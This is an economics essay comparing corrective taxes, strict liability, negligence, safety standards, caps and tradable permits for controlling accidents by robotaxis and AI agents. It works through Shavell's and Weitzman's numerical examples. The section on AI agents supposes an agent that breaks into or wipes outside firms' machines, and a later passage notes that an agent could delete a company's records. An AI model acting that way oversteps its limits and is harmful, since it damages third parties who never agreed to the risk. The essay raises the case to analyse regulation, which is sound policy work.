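# Taxes, liability and quantity limits as ways to control accidents caused by autonomous systems

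## The accident problem and the instruments for controlling it

Autonomous systems, such as driverless taxis, are machines and programs that act without a person deciding each step. They also include AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves. Both taxis and agents can harm people who never bought the service or agreed to the risk. Economists have argued about harm to outsiders for about a century, mostly over whether a government should tax the risk, make the firm pay for injuries afterwards, prescribe precautions, or limit the amount of the activity. Which remedy works best depends largely on what the firm, the regulator and the courts can find out about the danger.

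### A robotaxi firm and the people it can injure

On January 23, 2026, a driverless car run by the robotaxi company Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, opened an investigation. In its summary, NHTSA (2026) recorded one injury and noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

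Suppose a company of this kind is deciding how slowly its cars should pass schools. Slower cars complete fewer trips, and the company bears that whole loss. The benefit, a smaller chance of hitting a child, goes to families who may never ride in its cars. If the law does not make the company liable for injuries, the company still has some reason to be careful, because a crash damages its car and its reputation. But that reason can be much weaker than the harm would justify. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, points out that customers who know a product's risks will pay less for a dangerous one. This gives the company a further reason to protect passengers that does not extend to pedestrians, who pay no fare.

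An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on people who are not party to it. It distorts two decisions made by a firm that operates autonomous vehicles. The first is the level of care, or how safely the firm runs each mile, which depends on things like the vehicles' speed past a school, their sensors, and the testing done before a software update. The second is the activity level, or how many miles the firm runs.

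In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gives an example in which an accident costs the victim 100. Without care, the probability of an accident is 15 percent. Moderate care costs the injurer 3 and lowers the probability to 10 percent; high care costs 6 and lowers it to 8 percent. Expected harm, the sum of each possible harm times its probability, is therefore 15, 10 or 8. Adding the cost of care gives totals of 15, 13 and 14. Moderate care is best, even though high care would prevent more accidents, because moving from moderate to high care costs 3 more and reduces expected harm by only 2. A firm that does not have to compensate its victims considers only the cost of care, so it takes none.

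The firm also chooses its mileage, so a unit of activity here is a block of miles. In Shavell's example, the injurer gets total benefits of 40, 60, 69, 71 and 70 from one, two, three, four and five units. For a robotaxi firm, the benefit can be taken as what riders will pay minus running costs other than safety. Each unit driven with moderate care costs society 13, made up of 3 for care and 10 in expected harm. The second unit is worth driving because it adds 20 in benefit, but the third adds only 9. A firm that doesn't pay for the harm it causes will drive four units, because the fourth still adds 2 in benefit, and will take no care. Total benefit is then 71 and expected harm is 60, which leaves a net benefit of 11, compared with 34 from driving two units with moderate care.

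Marginal harm is the extra harm from one more unit. In this example it stays at 10 as long as the firm takes moderate care, because Shavell assumes that twice the driving causes twice the accidents. In other cases it may rise with each unit. A firm's control cost is what it gives up to reduce harm. Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, include the profit a firm forgoes by cutting output. A robotaxi firm's control cost thus covers better sensors and the profit lost on trips it no longer sells.

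The social goal follows from these pieces: the benefits of the activity, minus the costs of precaution and of accidents. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, already used that yardstick. In symbols, if *z* is the number of units, *b(z)* their benefit, *x* the spending on care per unit, *p(x)* the probability of an accident and *h* the harm, the aim is to make

*b(z) − z[x + p(x)h]*

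as large as possible. That means choosing the care that minimises *x + p(x)h*, and then adding units until the benefit of one more only just covers that sum.

This goal does not take into account who bears the loss. Shavell leaves out distribution because he thinks income taxes and transfers can correct it, but he concedes that the choice of legal rule might matter for distribution if they do not. For convenience, he also sets aside the idea that a wrongdoer owes the victim compensation, though he accepts that people care about it a good deal, especially after accidents.

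### Pigou, Coase and Calabresi

The English economist Arthur Pigou gave the problem its standard form. In *The Economics of Welfare*, he considered cases where one person sells a service to another and in doing so harms third parties who cannot make anyone compensate them. His examples included factory smoke and motor cars that wore out the roads. The buyer and seller have no reason to fix this in their contract, since neither suffers the damage. The state can fix it by taxing activities that harm outsiders and subsidising those that benefit them. Pigou saw this principle at work, "in a very incomplete and partial manner", in the British petrol duty and motor-car licence tax, which paid for roads. He also wanted an authority with power to limit the quantity of building directly where many people's actions interact in complicated ways, as in the growth of a town.

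In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) argued that economists had followed Pigou too quickly in turning to taxes, liability and zoning. He saw harm as reciprocal, since stopping A from harming B harms A, and thought the task was to find out which harm is larger. In his example, a cattle-raiser's steers trample a neighbouring farmer's crops. The first steer destroys $1 of crops a year, the second another $2 and the third another $3, so marginal harm rises with the size of the herd. If the cattle-raiser must pay for damage, the third steer adds $3 to his costs. If he need not pay, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, which he gives up by keeping the steer. The third steer costs him $3 either way, so when bargaining is free, the legal rule changes who is richer but not how many cattle he keeps.

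Coase thought the costs of bargaining were high enough to prevent many deals, since people have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps it. On a road these costs are prohibitive. A robotaxi company cannot know in advance which pedestrians will step in front of its cars, so it would need an agreement with every pedestrian in the city, including small children. The legal rule therefore does affect how carefully the cars drive.

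Coase is still right that the victim's conduct matters too. In another of Shavell's examples, precautions by the injurer alone reduce the total cost of care and accidents from 15 to 13, and precautions by both sides reduce it to 11. A rule that fully compensated every victim would remove the victim's reason to be careful. Shavell notes that this worry is weaker for serious injuries, which money does not make up for, and it is weaker still for a child outside a school.

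Guido Calabresi, a law professor at Yale, turned these ideas into a programme for accident law. Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, quotes Calabresi's 1970 book for the view that such law exists mainly to reduce "the sum of the costs of accidents and the costs of avoiding accidents". Calabresi added the cost of running the legal system, and suggested placing responsibility on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent the accident at least expense. Between a robotaxi firm and a pedestrian, that will often be the firm. Shavell finds the notion misleading where both parties should take precautions, as most road users should. Posner objects that Calabresi condemned the ordinary law of negligence as absurd without looking at how it worked or proposing a replacement, and that later studies found it does reduce accidents. Minimising Calabresi's sum is a good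 goal when mileage is fixed. When mileage is a choice, the benefits of driving must also be counted, because a city could otherwise bring the sum to zero by having no cars.

### Five instruments

Under a **corrective tax**, the firm pays the state a charge equal to the expected harm, whether or not an accident happens. In Shavell's example, the charge would be 15 per unit driven without care, 10 with moderate care and 8 with high care. The firm then faces the same total costs per unit as society (15, 13 and 14), so it takes moderate care and stops at two units. Kaplow and Shavell stress that the state needs to know only the schedule of expected harm, not the firm's control costs. But they assume that the state can measure the level of the externality. For smoke, that means measuring emissions, but for robotaxis it means measuring how risky the miles are, which is far harder than counting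 them. A flat charge of 10 per unit would still hold the firm to two units, but the firm would have no reason to spend anything on care, because care would not reduce the charge.

Under **strict liability**, the firm pays the victim for the whole harm after an accident, however careful it was. On average, it pays the same amount as it would under the tax, so it makes the same choices. The court has to establish that the firm's car caused the injury and how large the harm was, but it doesn't have to judge the driving. The state doesn't have to search for cases, because victims know about their injuries and bring the cases themselves. An insured firm still has an incentive to be careful if the insurer can observe its care and sets premiums to match. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.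 The firm must also have enough money to pay, and it may not if the harm is very large.

**Negligence.** Under this rule the firm also pays the victim afterwards, but only if it took less care than the law requires. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test as a formula, under which a party is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. In Shavell's numbers, moderate care costs 3 and prevents 5 in expected harm, so a firm that skips it is negligent. High care costs 3 more and prevents only 2 more, so the law does not require it. A court therefore has to know what the firm did, what else it could have done, and what each precaution costs and achieves. The firm takes moderate care and then owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it runs a third unit that is not worth its expected harm. Shavell thinks this flaw is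 minor for everyday activities but serious for those that stay dangerous even when done properly. Negligence is nonetheless the dominant rule, and courts mostly reserve strict liability for especially hazardous activities such as using explosives.

Under a **safety standard**, the regulator sets a required precaution or level of performance, and the firm pays to comply before or during use. The regulator needs much the same knowledge as a court in a negligence case, but needs it in advance and for every firm the rule covers. Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, illustrates the difficulty. Tesla certified that the car met all applicable federal safety standards and put a small number into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an audit the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab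 FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit covers, among other things, how far the certification rested on Tesla's judgement that certain standards do not apply to such a car.

**Quantity limit.** The state caps the number of cars, the miles they drive or the districts they serve, and the firm loses profit once the cap binds. To set the cap well, the state must know both the harm and the value of the forgone miles, and firms usually know that value much better than officials do. Kaplow and Shavell describe a cap as a tax that is zero up to the limit and prohibitive beyond it, as a step in their proof that a well-designed tax does better. A cap on miles also does not regulate how much care the firm takes.

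The table applies Shavell's figures to each instrument. The firm's choices under no rule, strict liability and negligence are his own results, and the other rows are calculated the same way.

| Rule | Care | Units run | Benefit | Cost of care | Expected harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | none | 4 | 71 | 0 | 60 | 11 |
| Corrective tax that varies with care | moderate | 2 | 60 | 6 | 20 | 34 |
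| Strict liability | moderate | 2 | 60 | 6 | 20 | 34 |
| Negligence | moderate | 3 | 69 | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| Standard requiring moderate care | moderate | 3 | 69 | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| Cap of two units, nothing else | none | 2 | 60 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Ban | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example a ban does worse than no rule, though it would do better than no rule if the technology were more dangerous. A cap of two units combined with a standard requiring moderate care would also reach 34, provided the state already knew that two was the right number. The tax and strict liability reach 34 without the state knowing that number.

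### AI agents and copied faults

An AI agent that damages other people's computer systems fits the same scheme. Suppose a company sells an agent for maintaining servers, and the agent sometimes breaks into or wipes machines belonging to firms that never dealt with the company. Care means testing the agent, limiting what it may touch and monitoring it while it runs. The activity level is the number of tasks it performs or copies in use, although no unit is as obvious as the mile. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) list cybersecurity among the externalities of AI and count measurement among the main obstacles to taxing them. They also observe that the speed, scale and growing autonomy that make AI useful also make its harms spread faster.

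Copies of the same software share its faults, and this already applies to some extent to robotaxi fleets. In November 2026 the American regulator opened a query covering 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether a software update had stopped them from driving past stopped school buses. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query...*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date when Waymo said the fix was fully in place. Waymo reported no collisions. The incidents happen one at a time, even when the cars share a fault, because each car has to encounter a stopped bus separately.

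An agent's failures need not be spread out in that way. If 1,000 installations each have a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of doing $100,000 of damage to outsiders, expected harm is $100,000 a year. If the installations fail independently, most years bring no incident, one or two. If they all share a flaw that a single event can trigger, each year has a one-in-a-thousand chance of bringing $100 million of damage and otherwise brings none. A tax on expected harm would be the same in both cases, but the timing of liability claims would differ. With independent failures, the company would almost certainly face a claim within ten years, while with the shared flaw it would have a 99 percent chance of facing none in that time.

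## Theory of taxes versus quantity limits

The cap of two units in Shavell's example worked only because the state knew the right number in advance. If the state does not know how much a robotaxi firm would lose by running fewer miles, it can either set a charge per mile and let the firm choose its mileage, or set the mileage itself. Economists have disagreed since the 1970s about which approach leads to smaller mistakes.

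### Weitzman's slope rule

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, compared the two methods for anything a central authority might want to regulate, from air pollution to ball bearings. An authority with full information can get the same result with either, because for each quantity there is a price that brings it about. The results differ when the authority has to commit to one price per unit or one quantity before it knows the firm's costs. Either choice will almost certainly turn out somewhat wrong, and Weitzman asked which error would cause the smaller loss.

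A small example shows the trade-off. Let *e* be the amount a firm drives in a city, in units of 100,000 miles a month. Assume it always takes the same level of care, so that miles can stand for risk. The firm's marginal control cost, meaning what it gives up by cutting the last unit, is θ − *e*. An unregulated firm keeps driving until that cost falls to zero, so it drives θ units. θ is 10 if demand for rides is weak and 14 if it is strong. The firm knows which, but the state knows only that the two are equally likely.

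Suppose each unit of driving does harm worth 6. The firm should stop where one more unit is worth 6 to it, which is at 4 units if demand is weak and at 8 if it is strong. A state that sets a limit must pick one number for both cases, and the best is 6. If demand is weak, the firm then drives 2 units too many. At 6 units, driving is worth 4 per unit to the firm and does harm of 6, a waste of 2 per unit. This waste falls steadily to zero at 4 units, so the total loss is the area of a triangle, half of 2 times 2, which is 2. If demand is strong, the firm drives 2 units too few and the loss is again 2. A flat tax of 6 per unit causes no loss, because the firm chooses to stop at 4 units when demand is weak and at 8 when it is strong.

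If marginal harm instead rises with driving, so that it equals *e*, the best amounts are 5 and 7. A limit of 6 is one unit away from each. The flat tax of 6 still leads the firm to drive 4 or 8, which is also one unit away from the best amount, but in the opposite direction. The expected loss is 1 under both policies.

Marginal harm may rise faster still. If it is 3*e* − 12, it is zero up to 4 units and then rises by 3 with each further unit. The best amounts are now 5.5 and 6.5, very close to the limit, and the expected loss under the limit falls to 0.5. The flat tax does much worse, with a loss of 4.5 whether demand is strong or weak. With strong demand the firm drives 8 units, the last of which is worth 6 to it and does harm of 12. With weak demand it stops at 4, where a little more driving would have done almost no harm.

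| Marginal harm | Best amount if θ is 10 or 14 | Expected loss, limit of 6 | Expected loss, flat tax of 6 | Expected loss, tax schedule equal to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 or 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| *e* | 5 or 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3*e* − 12 | 5.5 or 6.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

In all three rows, 6 is both the best limit and the best flat rate the state could choose. Weitzman's general formula explains the pattern. He wrote it for the production of something good, such as clean air. For a harmful activity, the advantage of a flat tax over a limit is

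*Δ = σ²(c − m) / 2c²*

where *σ²* is the variance of marginal control cost, *c* is how fast that cost falls with each extra unit, and *m* is how fast marginal harm rises. In the example *σ²* is 4 and *c* is 1, so the advantage is 2(1 − *m*). That comes to 2, 0 and −4, the same as the differences in the table. A flat tax is better when marginal control cost is steeper than marginal harm, and a limit is better when marginal harm is steeper. The formula is exact when both lines are straight and approximate when they bend.

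Weitzman suspected that prices go disastrously wrong more often than quantities do. A small error in the price produces a very large error in the quantity when *c* is close to zero. If marginal control cost in the example fell by only 0.1 with each unit, a shift of 2 in θ would move the firm's choice under a flat tax by 20 units instead of 2. Weitzman had factories in mind, but his concern applies fairly well to software, because a company that can copy an AI agent for almost nothing, and earn about the same profit on every copy, may face a marginal control cost nearly that flat.

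### One rate or a schedule of rates

Kaplow and Shavell accept Weitzman's arithmetic but object that it compares a limit with a badly designed tax. If marginal harm rises with driving, the state can let the tax rate rise too. When marginal harm is *e*, the rate is 5 once the firm reaches 5 units and 7 once it reaches 7. The firm keeps driving as long as a bit more driving is worth more than the tax on it, so it stops at 5 units if demand is weak and at 7 if demand is strong, which are the best amounts. The tax also leads to the best amounts in the steep case, so the last column of the table is zero whatever the slopes.

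The schedule also requires less knowledge. The state needs to know only the harm to write it, whereas setting the limit or the flat tax at 6 also required knowing the average of θ. This matters when a technology is changing quickly. If the cars become popular and θ rises to 20, while marginal harm is still *e*, the best amount becomes 10. A firm facing the schedule moves to 10 without any new decision by the state, while the old limit of 6 and the old flat tax of 6 would each produce a loss of 16.

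Weitzman had partly conceded this point in advance. He wrote that there was no legitimate reason to leave out a whole schedule of expected benefits or a two-tier price, and that he considered only single prices and quantities because they are "easily comprehended, traditionally employed, and frequently contrasted". He added in a footnote that more complicated signals have real costs, and he assumed these were large enough to rule such signals out. The dispute is therefore largely about whether a rising tax is too complicated to use.

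It is hard to see why a tax schedule with rising rates would be too complex for one firm. Kaplow and Shavell point out that ordinary people look up their income tax, which has rising rates, in a table. A crude schedule is often good enough. If marginal harm is *e* at *e* units, a rate of 5 on the first six units and 7 on any further units leads the firm to choose exactly 5 or 7 units. Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington (2010) report in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control under Asymmetric Information* that regulators in several jurisdictions apply stepped charges to pollution, usually with two steps. They also report that the more elaborate schemes in the economic literature are rarely, if ever, used, and attribute this to their complexity. Most of that complexity comes from giving every firm its own schedule.

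### Uncertain harm

The analysis so far has assumed that the state knows the harm exactly, but it won't for a new driverless system. Kaplow and Shavell trace the view that this uncertainty favours limits partly to the economists William Baumol and Wallace Oates, who argued for aiming at a target quantity because harm is so hard to measure. Kaplow and Shavell suspect that many people also think a limit protects better against a very large harm.

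Their proof that a tax is still better is short. The firm spends *x* on control. The resulting level of the externality is *e(x, θ)*, where the firm knows θ and the state does not. Harm is *h(e, η)*, where η stands for everything about the danger that nobody can yet observe, and *f(η)* is its probability density. The state announces a tax *t(e)*, and the firm chooses *x* to minimise

*x + t(e(x, θ)).*

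Imagine now a benevolent planner who knows θ, though not η, and can order the firm to spend any amount. This planner would minimise the control cost plus the expected harm:

*x + ∫ h(e(x, θ), η) f(η) dη.*

The state cannot do better than this planner, who has the same aim and more information. But it can do equally well, by setting

*t(e) = ∫ h(e, η) f(η) dη,*

so that the tax at each level equals expected harm at that level. The firm's problem is then the planner's problem, and it makes the planner's choice. Since a limit amounts to one particular tax schedule, it cannot beat the best one. The outcome will still look wrong afterwards, when people find out how dangerous the system really was. It is the best available to a state that does not know.

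In the example, a limit reduces the harm from a rare disaster only slightly more than the schedule does. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that the driving is harmless and a 1 percent chance that marginal harm is 100*e*. Expected marginal harm is again *e*, so the schedule is unchanged and the firm drives 5 or 7 units. If the disaster happens, total harm averages 1,850 under the schedule and is 1,800 under a limit of 6, a difference of less than 3 percent. Because the disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening, the 50 saved is worth 0.5 in expectation, while the limit raises the average control cost by 1.5, from 18.5 to 20. If a state is more averse to disasters than their expected cost justifies, it can count that extra aversion as part of the harm, which raises the tax rates but doesn't change the argument.

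The proof does need a probability for each possible harm. In *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty*, Hill (2024) studies carbon policy when science provides no such probabilities, and judges each policy by its highest expected total cost across all the probability distributions that the evidence allows. If the evidence gives only a range of possible control costs, the best permit quantity is never worse than the best tax, and it is strictly better if nobody knows how steeply control costs rise. A state regulating AI agents for the first time may well be in that position.

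Hill's tax, however, is a single rate, like Weitzman's. Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning appears to carry over to a tax schedule that charges the worst-case expected harm at each level. For any θ, the firm would then choose the level with the lowest sum of control cost and worst-case harm, and that sum cannot exceed the sum at a fixed limit. In the example with marginal harm of *e*, but with no probabilities assigned to θ, the best limit and the best flat tax by Hill's test are both 7. The worst-case total cost is 49 under the limit, the flat tax and the schedule. If demand turns out weak, though, the cost is 25 under the schedule and 29 under the other two. Hill's result is a good reason to distrust a flat tax where control costs are obscure, but it doesn't show that a limit is better than a rising tax schedule.

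### Ordinary crashes and faults that strike a whole fleet

How much this matters in practice depends on whether accidents are more like the case in the first row of the table or the third. No study has measured the slope of marginal harm for a robotaxi fleet, so what follows is inferred from the theory.

Ordinary crashes are independent of each other. A car that misjudges a cyclist on one street does not make another car more likely to do so across town, so twice as many miles lead to roughly twice as many crashes. The harm from each additional mile is therefore nearly constant, and a single tax rate per mile is enough. Weitzman and his critics agree that such a tax is better than a cap in this case. Marginal harm may rise somewhat if additional cars crowd the streets.

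A fault in shared software can disable every car at once. The marginal harm from adding a car rises with fleet size when each stalled car does more damage the more others stall. Ten stopped cars are a nuisance, but a thousand may block ambulances. If each stalled car does the same damage however many others stall, doubling the fleet only doubles the expected harm, and marginal harm stays constant. Suppose ordinary crashes cost outsiders $2,000 per car per year, and each year there is a 1 percent chance of a fault that stops the whole fleet and does damage of $200 times the square of the number of cars. One more car then adds about $2,400 a year to expected harm in a fleet of 100 and about $6,000 in a fleet of 1,000. A flat charge set for the small fleet would be less than half of what the large fleet should pay for its last car.

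Damage of this kind may have a threshold, a number of stalled cars beyond which emergency services stop working. If the state knew the number exactly, it should charge a prohibitive rate for exceeding it, which amounts to a cap. Kaplow (2010), in *Taxes, Permits, and Climate Change*, points out that nobody knows where such thresholds lie, and that averaging over the possible locations makes expected harm rise gradually instead of jumping at one point. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 500 and 1,500 cars, a fault in a fleet larger than the threshold does $100 million of extra damage, and the chance of a fault is 1 percent a year. Each car between the 500th and the 1,500th then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the one that crosses the threshold, so it adds $1,000 a year to expected harm, and the state can charge that amount. A cap at 500 would forbid all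 of those cars, including those worth far more than $1,000 a year.

### Emergencies

Weitzman thought an authority should not "fool around" with prices in an emergency. He gave the example of a rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. If the authority offered a price for each flight, it could not be sure how many planes would come, and too few would mean disaster. Ordering airlines to send planes would provide the number needed, but it would cost more than necessary because some airlines could spare planes more cheaply than others.

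This is another steep case, and a schedule can again handle it by paying a large amount for each flight up to the number needed and nothing for flights beyond that. Another objection to taxes is that they take too long to change. Kaplow and Shavell reply with the example of a weather inversion that makes smoke unusually harmful for a day. They see no reason why telling firms to cut emissions by a given amount should be quicker than telling them that the tax has gone up.

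For a fleet with a dangerous fault, the two methods have nearly the same effect. If each unit of driving now does harm of 20 and is worth at most 14 to the firm, a tax of 20 stops all driving, and so does an order to stop. The state doesn't need to know θ precisely for either. An order has an advantage that Kaplow and Shavell don't discuss, which is that it requires the firm to stop immediately, whereas a tax works only if the firm calculates correctly and expects to have to pay. This is a good reason to give the state the power to ground a fleet, but it does little to show how large the fleet should be on a normal day.

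### When the most profitable driving is the most dangerous

The proof for uncertain harm also assumes that harm is unrelated to control costs. Weitzman noted in another footnote that a connection could change his result. If control is expensive when it is most valuable, a firm facing a flat tax will cut back least when it should cut back most. Stavins (1996), in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, concluded that with plausible numbers this effect can make a limit better where the usual analysis favours a tax, and that the opposite reversal is less likely.

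Kaplow and Shavell think the problem seldom arises because, for example, the harm a pollutant does to the lungs has little to do with the price of a filter. They add that Stavins and Weitzman again assume a fixed, flat tax rate, and that the best tax schedule would still be superior to a limit, though it would no longer equal expected harm.

For autonomous systems, it is easier to imagine demand and harm rising together. Demand for rides is higher on crowded streets, where there are more people to hit. An AI agent with broad access to a company's computers is worth more to the customer and can do more damage. Suppose, in the example, that harm is 5 per unit if demand is weak and 7 if it is strong. The best amounts are then 5 and 7, and the limit of 6 and the flat tax of 6 each have an expected loss of 0.5. A tax rate equal to the amount, *e*, has no expected loss, even though harm per unit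 does not depend on *e*. The rising rate works because a firm's choice to drive more is a sign that it is operating where driving is dangerous.

If the connection between demand and harm is stronger, a tax may do no better than a limit. Suppose harm per unit is 3 when demand is weak and 9 when it is strong. The best amounts are now 7 and 5, so the firm should drive less when driving is more profitable. No tax based on *e* alone can achieve this, because any schedule that stops the firm at 5 when demand is strong will stop it at 5 or earlier when demand is weak. The best schedule holds the firm at 6 in both cases, as a limit would. The expected loss is then 0.5, compared with 4.5 under a flat tax of 6. "Superior" is therefore too strong for this case, because the best schedule is never worse than a limit but may be no better, and a tax set at expected harm can be much worse.

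If demand and danger rise together at certain hours and in certain districts, the state can solve this problem with a more precise tax, provided it can observe where and when the cars drive. It can charge 3 per unit when danger is low and 9 when it is high. The firm will then choose on its own to supply 7 units in the first case and 5 in the second.

### Several firms on the same streets

With more than one firm, marginal harm depends on the total amount of driving, so taxing each firm on its own rising schedule no longer works. If a large operator pays 7 on its last mile and a small one pays 2, the small firm drives miles worth only 2 to it while the large firm gives up miles worth nearly 7, even though the harm is the same whoever drives them. Each firm should pay one common rate, equal to marginal harm at the total amount of driving, but no firm knows that total when it plans its week.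 Kaplow and Shavell suggest that firms would soon learn to estimate it, as they estimate next week's fuel price, or that the state could announce a flat rate for each period and correct it afterwards.

The state can correct a mistaken tax because the firm's response to it reveals information. Suppose marginal harm is *e* and the state begins with a flat rate of 6. If it sees 4 units of driving, it can infer that θ is 10 and lower the rate to 5. If it sees 8, it can infer that θ is 14 and raise the rate to 7. Under a limit of 6, it sees 6 units in both cases and learns only that the firm would like to drive more. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that a mistaken limit can stay mistaken for decades. Weitzman had argued that an authority using quantities could learn costs by watching what firms spend. That may be true of filters and sensors, but it is less likely for a robotaxi firm under a cap, because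 its main cost is the lost profit on trips it never sold, which it has a strong incentive to exaggerate.

The firm may also try to mislead a state that adjusts its tax. Kennedy and colleagues raise this objection to rates that follow firms' behaviour, and Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge the problem when there are few firms. The example suggests that the incentive can be strong. A firm with a θ of 14 and a tax of 6 could drive 4 units instead of 8, giving up 8 in profit, to make the state think demand is weak. The rate would then fall to 5 instead of rising to 7, which is worth 16 to the firm in the next period. A city with two robotaxi operators should expect some of this. With a single operator, the state can avoid it by publishing the whole schedule at the start and not changing it.

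Even a flat tax that never changes does better against separate quotas as the number of firms grows, because firms that can cut back at low cost do most of the cutting under a tax, while separate quotas ignore differences in cost. In the steep case of the example, where one firm loses 4 more under a flat tax than under a limit, Weitzman's formula gives the tax an advantage of 2 − 6/*n* over separate quotas for *n* equal firms with unrelated costs. The two methods do equally well with three firms, and the tax does better with four or more. However, rival robotaxi firms are unlikely to have unrelated costs, because they use similar technology and sell to the same riders. If the correlation between their costs is one half, quotas do better in this case however many firms there are.

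### Tradable permits

A state can limit the total and still let the cheapest cuts come first by issuing permits that firms can trade. For example, an operator that values a unit of driving at 7 buys the permit from one that values it at 2. Weitzman credits the idea to the economist J. H. Dales and considers it better in theory than separate quotas. But the state still sets the total without knowing control costs, so the slope rule applies to permits just as it does to a limit on one firm.

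Permits, however, have a price, which reveals information that an ordinary limit hides. Suppose the example now describes a whole industry, with marginal harm of *e* and 6 permits in circulation. Marginal harm is then 6, and the permits trade at 4 if θ is 10 and at 8 if θ is 14. At a price of 4, the last unit is worth less than the harm it does, so the state should withdraw permits until the price and marginal harm are both 5. At a price of 8, the last unit is worth more than the harm it does, so the state should issue permits until both are 7. Kaplow describes this as the mirror image of a rising tax, because the quantity depends on the price rather than the price on the quantity.

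Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, had already combined the two. According to Kaplow and Shavell, they showed that a mixture of flat taxes and quantity limits does better than either alone. Kaplow also credits them with a version that needs no later adjustment. The state issues numbered permits and charges a fee for using each one equal to the marginal harm of that unit, so the first costs 1, the second 2, and so on. Firms use the permits with the lowest fees first and stop when the fee reaches what another unit is worth to them, at about 5 or 7 in the example. If they stop at 5, the second permit sells for 3, so its price and fee total 5, as they do for every other permit in use. Kennedy and colleagues say that the best settings for Roberts and Spence's mixed scheme can be worked out on paper only under very special conditions, and that the trading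 adds administrative work.

Tradable permits raise two further difficulties for robotaxis. First, the permit price may be distorted if the market has only a few large operators. Mansur (2007), in a later paper also called *Prices vs. Quantities*, notes that a firm cannot change a fixed tax rate by changing its emissions, but under tradable permits its decisions affect the permit price for itself and its rivals. Second, trading treats all units as interchangeable. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* extends Weitzman's model to show that fixed quotas can beat tradable ones when the regulated goods are not close substitutes. A mile on an empty ring road is not a close substitute for a mile past a school at eight in the morning, and free trading between them would let firms concentrate their driving wherever fares are highest. A state could issue separate permits for each district,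 but each market would then have even fewer traders.

### Measuring the activity and collecting the tax

Kaplow and Shavell's proof depends on the tax *t(e)*, which the state can charge only if it can measure *e*. Kaplow answers that a limit needs the same measurement, since an inspector has to know the level to tell whether the firm has exceeded the limit. That is right for smoke from a chimney, but Weitzman observed that a pass-or-fail check is sometimes much cheaper than a continuous measurement. He gave the example of open-pit mines, where nobody can record how much pollution seeps into the ground but anyone can see whether the mine has installed the equipment to prevent it. Montero (2004), in *Pollution markets with imperfectly observed emissions*, found that standards can do better than permits when the regulator sees each firm's technology but neither its emissions nor its output.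 The same may hold for robotaxis, since officials can inspect their sensors but cannot easily measure their risk.

People do not agree on what a tax or limit on AI agents should count. Two candidates are the amount of computation and the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads or writes. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of a token tax, objects that computation is an unstable measure because the same output can take more or less of it. But the paper aims to tax the economic value that AI displaces, and tokens are no better than computation as a measure of danger, since an agent can delete a company's records with a very short command. The paper also accepts that a token tax would be expensive to administer, but replies that governments stand to lose far more in revenue. That reply does not justify a corrective tax, whose purpose is to change what firms do. *Pitfalls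 of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends computation and cost as triggers for duties such as registration, since they may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate the risk themselves. It agrees that they can be poor measures of risk, and that rules restricting how firms deploy a model would need a careful weighing of costs and benefits. A tax on a poor proxy leads firms to reduce the proxy, but not necessarily the risk. Faivre and Cen warn of this kind of gaming, and of taxes that fall on the wrong people.

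The state must also collect the tax, which firms have good reason to resist. Boyd, of the research institute Resources for the Future, says pollution taxes are rare partly because a taxed firm pays both for control and for the harm that remains. With marginal harm of *e*, the firm in the example bears a total of 25 under the schedule if demand is weak and 49 if it is strong, compared with 8 and 32 under a limit of 6. On average, the schedule is better for society by 1 but worse for the firm by 17, so a firm with any influence will lobby for the limit. Kaplow and Shavell set politics and administrative costs aside. Their proof also assumes that the firm will pay whatever *t(e)* comes to, but a firm that expects to be insolvent or out of reach before the tax is due will drive as if the rate were zero.

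## Theory of liability, taxes and safety standards under imperfect observation

Strict liability avoids the problem of measuring risk because a court acts only after an accident, when it needs to establish only the harm and its cause. But victims do not always sue, and a firm that expects to pay for only part of the harm it causes will take too little care. *A Comparison of Taxes, Regulation, and Liability Rules under Imperfect Information* (White and Wittman, 1983) examines the choice between these three methods when nobody has all the facts, and Shavell studied the same choice in a series of models over the next three decades.

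### Liability or a safety standard

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argues that the choice between liability and a safety standard depends on four considerations: whether the firm or the state knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, illustrates the role of knowledge with someone cutting down a tree in a backyard. No agency could know as well as the owner whether the tree might land on the neighbour's garage, so liability suits the case. By contrast, everyone knows that driving fast past a school is dangerous, and an agency's medical experts may understand a toxic chemical better than the firm that uses it. A robotaxi firm normally knows far more than an official about how its cars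 handle a particular junction, but a regulator that collects crash reports from every firm may be the first to notice a fault that several fleets share.

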